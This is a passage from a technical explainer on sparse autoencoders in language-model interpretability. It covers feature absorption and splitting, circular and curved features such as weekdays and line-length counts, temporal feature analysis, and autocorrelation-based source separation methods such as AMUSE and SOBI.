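Matryoshka had the least absorption on Gemma and Llama. Jin and colleagues prefer C²R because it reconstructs better, but the difference is small: C²R scored 0.963 on Gemma and Matryoshka 0.960, where 1 means that the reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Both C²R and OrtSAE push similar directions apart, which could distort features whose true directions overlap. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this risk for C²R. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reduced absorption by masking during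 training, but explained variance fell as masking increased.

An SAE with a low absorption rate can also have other errors. The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow, so they hedge. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso point out that hedging adds some of the "labrador" feature to the encoder weights of the "dog" latent, while absorption subtracts it. They therefore gave the inner dictionaries less weight. In an artificial test with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 made the two errors nearly cancel.

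On Gemma 2 2B, they multiplied the weight by 0.75 for each step inward. This gave better results than either an ordinary or a standard Matryoshka SAE on splitting, classification with a few latents and targeted probe perturbation. The probe perturbation result is weak support, because Chanin later found that the score was unrelated to true feature recovery at its standard setting. They also showed that one weight can't always balance every group of features. On artificial data where the true features are known, different research groups have ranked Matryoshka SAEs both first and last.

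Absorption can also be partial. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested several hierarchical SAEs on image data. In Matryoshka SAEs, the general latent was less often completely silent, but a strongly active specific latent still tended to weaken it. A design with a fixed hierarchy kept general and specific latents active together, but the supposedly specific latents were rarely more specific than the general ones. Constraining which latents are active together therefore doesn't ensure that their meanings form a hierarchy.

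### A fault or a choice of resolution?

Bussmann and colleagues treat splitting as a fault because the network may use the general concept itself. If a later layer responds to punctuation marks in general, a dictionary with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks hides that simple rule. Jin and colleagues add that the extra latents take up room the dictionary could use for features it has missed.

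*A is for Absorption* is less concerned about splitting. It describes an SAE with separate latents for words that start with a capital L and a lowercase l, and considers this not necessarily a problem, because both latents were easy to find and either level of detail might be useful. Splitting also preserves the general direction. With both dictionaries in the first table, the reconstruction of a labrador still has a "dog" coordinate of 1, so a later layer that reads this coordinate would respond in the same way.

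Researchers can also recover some general concepts after training. Grandien and colleagues linked latents that tended to be active together, and found sensible hierarchies even in an ordinary TopK SAE, where they covered about a third of the latents. In a Matryoshka SAE trained on CLIP, an image-text model, one general latent for "pool" covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP learned from captions in which these things share a word, so the grouping, though odd for pictures, probably reflects the network rather than an error of the SAE.

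Whether it matters that a dictionary splits "dog" into breeds therefore depends on how the network uses the shared "dog" component. If changing that component affects later layers in the same way for every breed, a dictionary without a "dog" latent omits something the network uses. If later layers treat each breed differently, the breed latents may be the better description. Changing the dictionary's size doesn't show which case holds, because the objective favours finer latents in both.

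Absorption is harder to defend as a choice of resolution. Dorrell describes it as splitting in which one of the specific categories is "none of the others", so a researcher who knew all the absorbing latents could combine them with the general one. In practice, the exceptions look arbitrary, and a researcher can't tell from the label "starts with S" that the latent is inactive on "short". A latent used to detect deceptive behaviour could have similar gaps, and looking at its strongest examples wouldn't help to find them, because the missing cases aren't among those examples. Finding them requires an independent list of cases in which the latent should be active, which is easy to make for first letters but much harder for deception.

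## Features that trace curves or persist over time

"Dog" and "labrador" depend on each other, but each can still have a single direction, whereas days of the week seem to need more than one. In language models, the seven days lie in calendar order around a circle, so locating a day takes two directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found such circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and plotting what each group reconstructed.

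A feature counts as truly multidimensional if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test because they vary independently, and breeds of dog might fail because usually only one is present. A circle passes because its coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, are usually both non-zero and depend on each other, since their squares add up to 1.

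A point on a circle is a weighted sum of two fixed directions, so the premise that activations are sums of fixed directions still holds in a weaker form. But the feature no longer has one direction with one strength. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, ICA can't choose a pair of axes for the feature, because the excess kurtosis is −1.5 along every direction in the plane.

### Many latents for one circle

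Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, reproduce every point on a circle exactly. Adding more latents can still lower an SAE's loss. The table gives values for evenly spaced latents and a circle of radius 1.

| Latents | Average l1 norm for an exact fit | Average squared error with one latent active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.006 |

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proved in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that the l1 penalty favors adding latents to a plane that two latents already span. Suppose the two latents lie along the axes and the penalty reduces each one's strength by 0.1. The point (0.6, 0.8) then gets the code (0.5, 0.7), leaving a remainder of (0.1, 0.1). Another latent lowers the loss if its direction overlaps with the remainder by more than 0.1, and a diagonal latent overlaps by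 0.14. The same argument works for any new direction in the plane.

This proof assumes ideal codes and doesn't cover TopK. A separate theorem applies when an SAE may use only k latents for a d-dimensional feature, with k less than d. The number of directions needed then grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k), where ε is the largest error allowed. For six dimensions and two active latents, halving the allowed error quadruples this lower bound.

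In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on a circle and saw the same pattern, with each latent active on one arc. The loss kept falling as latents were added, until there were dozens. They worried that a large SAE might use its latents on a few common curves instead of finding rare features. In one simulation, a single common curve took up so many of 100 million latents that the SAE found only 3 million features.

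That result depends on how quickly the benefit of finer arcs shrinks and on how rare the remaining features are, and neither is known for a real model. The SAEs also stopped adding useful arcs early when the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, probably because the one-pass encoder uses a fixed threshold to confine a latent to an arc. With a fixed threshold, a latent that responds within 15 degrees of its direction at radius 1 would respond within 61 degrees at radius 2, and not at all at radius 0.5. If real features vary in strength like this, the problem may be small.

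### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A model may represent the seven days of the week as points on a circle without using the space between them. Engels and colleagues thought models might use this space, because phrases such as "early morning" moved a day's representation slightly towards the previous day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* on Llama 3.1 8B and two other models.

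Researchers moved the activation for a weekday around the circle at an early layer, in equal steps, and measured the change in the model's output. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Clock times shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Another test used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

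Sentences that left the day ambiguous between two options didn't fill the gaps between days either. Their representations mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre. In ordinary web text, the surrounding words shifted the representations of all seven days together, and seven separate clusters remained after Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift.

If the model has seven states, seven latents, one for each day, describe them well, and the arcs a sparse method finds are not an artefact. The order of the days is still visible in the angles between the decoder directions. But weekdays are an easy case for this conclusion because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues haven't yet tested a concept that varies continuously, such as colour.

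### Counting characters along a curve

The length of a line of text is closer to a continuous quantity. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line breaks, even though it sees tokens, not characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activation vectors for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. The averages trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. They explain the shape as a compromise, because a straight line would leave neighbouring counts too close together and 150 perpendicular directions would take up too many of the layer's dimensions. The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. When they replaced the average for the true count with the average for another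 count, within those six dimensions, the model's prediction about whether to break the line changed.

A crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, gave a dictionary of 10 million features, ten of which cover the curve. For instance, one is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. At most character counts, two of the ten are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them. The ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

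The model's count of characters in a line is the strongest argument for leaving sparse methods as they are. Splitting the count into features that each cover a range loses little, because the count itself is imprecise. Classifiers trained to read it from the activations had a typical error of five characters. The features were also stable, with similar families appearing in dictionaries of different sizes, though some features split further by line width. A feature for "35 to 55 characters" is therefore an accurate but incomplete description of the count, whereas a "starts with S" latent that misses "short" fails to detect a word it should.

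Gurnee and colleagues still found that describing the computation with features makes it more complicated, which they call a "complexity tax". To detect the end of a line, attention heads rotate the curve for the character count until it lines up with a similar curve for the line width. In that description, this one rotation becomes many interactions between pairs of features. Analyzing the curve directly avoids this, but it took a lot of research time and required knowing which quantity to look for.

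### When the patches are less tidy

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two clean ways for an SAE to capture a curve. A few latents can all be active together and span the curve's subspace, or latents can take turns, each covering part of the curve. In Llama 3.1 8B, five types of SAE did neither. Reconstructing a curve took many more latents than its number of dimensions, and the latents overlapped redundantly, a pattern Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, some followed the last digit and became active once a decade, while others followed the decade.

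In artificial data made from 48 known shapes, the SAEs captured the shapes best at an L0 of about 4. Unrelated shapes shared latents when L0 was lower, and too many latents were active at each point when it was higher.

A researcher can try to regroup the latents afterwards. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar decoder directions, but this worked poorly because latents on opposite sides of a curve point in different directions. Co-activation worked better, because latents that tile a curve are active together less often than chance would predict, while latents that span it are active together. Bhalla and colleagues used these patterns to recover groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They regard regrouping as an unreliable workaround until better methods exist.

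They also suggest that curves explain why SAEs trained twice on the same data learn different latents, since many tilings fit equally well. This explains little for a circle, the simplest case. If eight evenly spaced latents tile the circle, two tilings can differ by at most 22.5 degrees, so every latent in one has a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, well above the usual matching threshold of 0.7. The explanation works only if the features have more dimensions or the tilings are coarser.

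Dalili and Mahdavi instead changed the SAE so that each unit is a small subspace. Their version for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups of six directions and activates 20 groups per token. Sparsity limits only the number of active groups, so a group can represent a whole circle and still count as one. A separate penalty discourages each group from using more dimensions than it needs.

| | Subspace SAE | Best of three ordinary SAEs |
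|---|---|---|
| Identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Absorption within families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Absorption of first letters | 11.3% | 25.3% |
| Score for predicting activity from a description | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The family absorption test gives the new method an advantage because it compares a whole group with single latents. The first-letter test scores single coordinates for both methods, so its result is stronger evidence. In Mistral 7B, removing one group's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86% to 41% in places where a month name was expected. The lower score for descriptions may be unavoidable, since one sentence has to describe everything in a group.

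### What an SAE assumes about neighbouring tokens

The subject of a paragraph or the speaker in a dialogue stays the same for many tokens, but an SAE encodes each token separately. *Priors in Time* derives the assumption behind this. Minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the most probable codes, if we treat the loss as a negative log probability. The penalty for a text is a sum over its tokens, so the corresponding probability is a product:

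p(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T)),

where z_t is the code of token t and R is the measure of sparsity. The SAE therefore treats the codes as independent draws from one distribution. The number of active latents has the same distribution on the tenth token as on the five-hundredth.

Neighbouring tokens can still have similar codes, because similar activation vectors get similar codes. But training doesn't reward features for persisting across tokens, and shuffling all the tokens would leave the loss unchanged.

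The paper then measured activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation between a token's vector and earlier ones changed with position in the text, which would not happen if the distribution were fixed. The 500 preceding vectors explained up to 80% of the variance of the current one. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would explain about 22% of the variance of an evenly spread signal. Real activations favour some directions, so vectors from unrelated text would probably explain more than 22% too, but the link to context is clearly strong.

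A third measurement is less convincing. The effective number of dimensions that the activations occupy, across many texts, rose steadily with position, and *Priors in Time* infers that later tokens need more concepts. However, if every token has exactly one active feature, this measure gives 10 when the feature is chosen from 10 perpendicular ones and 100 when it is chosen from 100. The rise shows that texts become more varied as they go on, which could happen even if the number of active features per token stayed constant.

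### Splitting off the predictable part

The paper's alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation vector into two parts.

1. An attention layer compares the current token with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of their codes. This is the predictable part.
2. The method subtracts what this part reconstructs from the activation vector.
3. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder finds a sparse code for the remainder, which is the new part.

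Both parts use the same dictionary, but only the new part has to be sparse. On Gemma 2 2B, the method explained 73% of the variance in stories, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and the two methods tied on web text and source code. The gain is in what the codes contain. A further test split the activations into slowly and quickly changing halves with equal energy and compared each half with the codes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

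| Code | Slow half | Fast half |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

In 50 artificial stories, the predictable part was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. In chat transcripts, it separated the user's text from the assistant's. Ordinary SAE codes mostly grouped tokens of the same word together.

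Some of this is a result of the design, because an average over earlier tokens changes slowly whatever it contains. The same caution applies to later methods. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains some latents to stay similar on adjacent tokens, and to differ between texts so that they don't become constant. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each feature its own timescale. Its slow features were smooth only after the method accumulated their activity over time. Token by token, they were less smooth than the latents of a standard SAE.

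An intervention gives better evidence. The researchers assigned nine words to a three-by-three grid and gave Gemma a list of words tracing a random walk through it. The model learned to predict neighbours on the grid. The researchers then used the predictable part to replace the last word's representation with that of another square. For four of the nine squares, the model's predictions moved to the new square's neighbours. None of the other codes allowed this edit. Four out of nine is a modest success, but the grid existed only in that text, so the predictable part must have captured something the model had inferred from context.

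The method also assumes that the new part is independent between tokens, and a single attention layer may miss some kinds of dependence. In a late layer of Llama, the new part eventually accounted for most of the reconstruction.

### Separating signals by how long they last

One signal processing method uses persistence to separate sources without assuming sparsity. Like ICA, it first whitens the recordings, but it finds the remaining rotation from autocorrelation, the correlation between a signal and a delayed copy of itself.

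Take the two whitened signals from the two-microphone example, z₁ = (2s₁ + 3s₂)/√13 and z₂ = (3s₁ − 2s₂)/√13. Suppose that the voices have autocorrelations of 0.9 and 0.2 at a delay of one sample, and that neither voice is correlated with the other at any delay. The covariances between the whitened signals at one moment and the next are then

| | z₁ one sample later | z₂ one sample later |
|---|---|---|
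| z₁ now | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| z₂ now | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions it scales without rotating, are (2, 3)/√13 and (3, −2)/√13, with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.2. These eigenvectors are the columns of the whitened mixing matrix, so the voices are separated. If both voices had an autocorrelation of 0.5, the matrix would have 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere after any rotation, and we could not use it to separate them.

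This procedure is known as AMUSE. Its weakness is that it relies on one delay, and two sources may happen to match there. SOBI uses several delays and looks for the rotation that brings all the matrices as close to diagonal as possible. It can't separate sources whose autocorrelations match at every delay used, as *Determining the signal dimension in second order source separation* (2018) notes. Miettinen, Illner and colleagues (2014), in *Separation of uncorrelated stationary time series using autocovariance matrices*, set out the model behind both methods:

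- there are as many recordings as sources, and the mixing matrix is invertible;
- the sources are uncorrelated with each other at every delay;
- each source is stationary, so its variance and autocorrelations don't change over time;
- the autocorrelations differ enough to tell the sources apart.

Unlike ICA, the method allows any number of the sources to be Gaussian. The sources can also be active all the time, so the method would suit the hum of a refrigerator, and perhaps the dense latents that seem to follow the current idea in a text.

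Token sequences don't meet these conditions well. Superposition violates the first, as it does for ICA, because a layer with 2,304 dimensions can yield at most 2,304 sources. The second fails in language because an opening bracket makes a closing bracket more likely a few tokens later, so their features are correlated across time even if they are never active on the same token.

The changing autocorrelations in *Priors in Time* break the third condition. But if the mixing matrix stays fixed and the sources are uncorrelated with each other at every pair of positions, the right rotation still makes the covariance matrices diagonal after they are averaged over positions.

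The last condition divides the features into two groups. A feature tied to a single word, such as "short", is rarely active on two tokens in a row, so its autocorrelation is close to zero. AMUSE or SOBI could hardly tell thousands of such features apart, although they are the easiest ones for a sparse method. Slow features should be easier to distinguish, but only with enough data. If 2,304 autocorrelations were spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbouring values would differ by about 0.0004, while a million independent samples would give a typical error of about 0.001. Using several delays helps because two sources need to differ at only one of them.

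If a feature traces a circle, with all angles equally common and movement in either direction equally likely, its two coordinates have the same autocorrelation at every delay. SOBI then can't choose axes within the circle's plane. This is harmless, because a researcher would want to find the plane, and SOBI can still separate it from sources with different autocorrelations.
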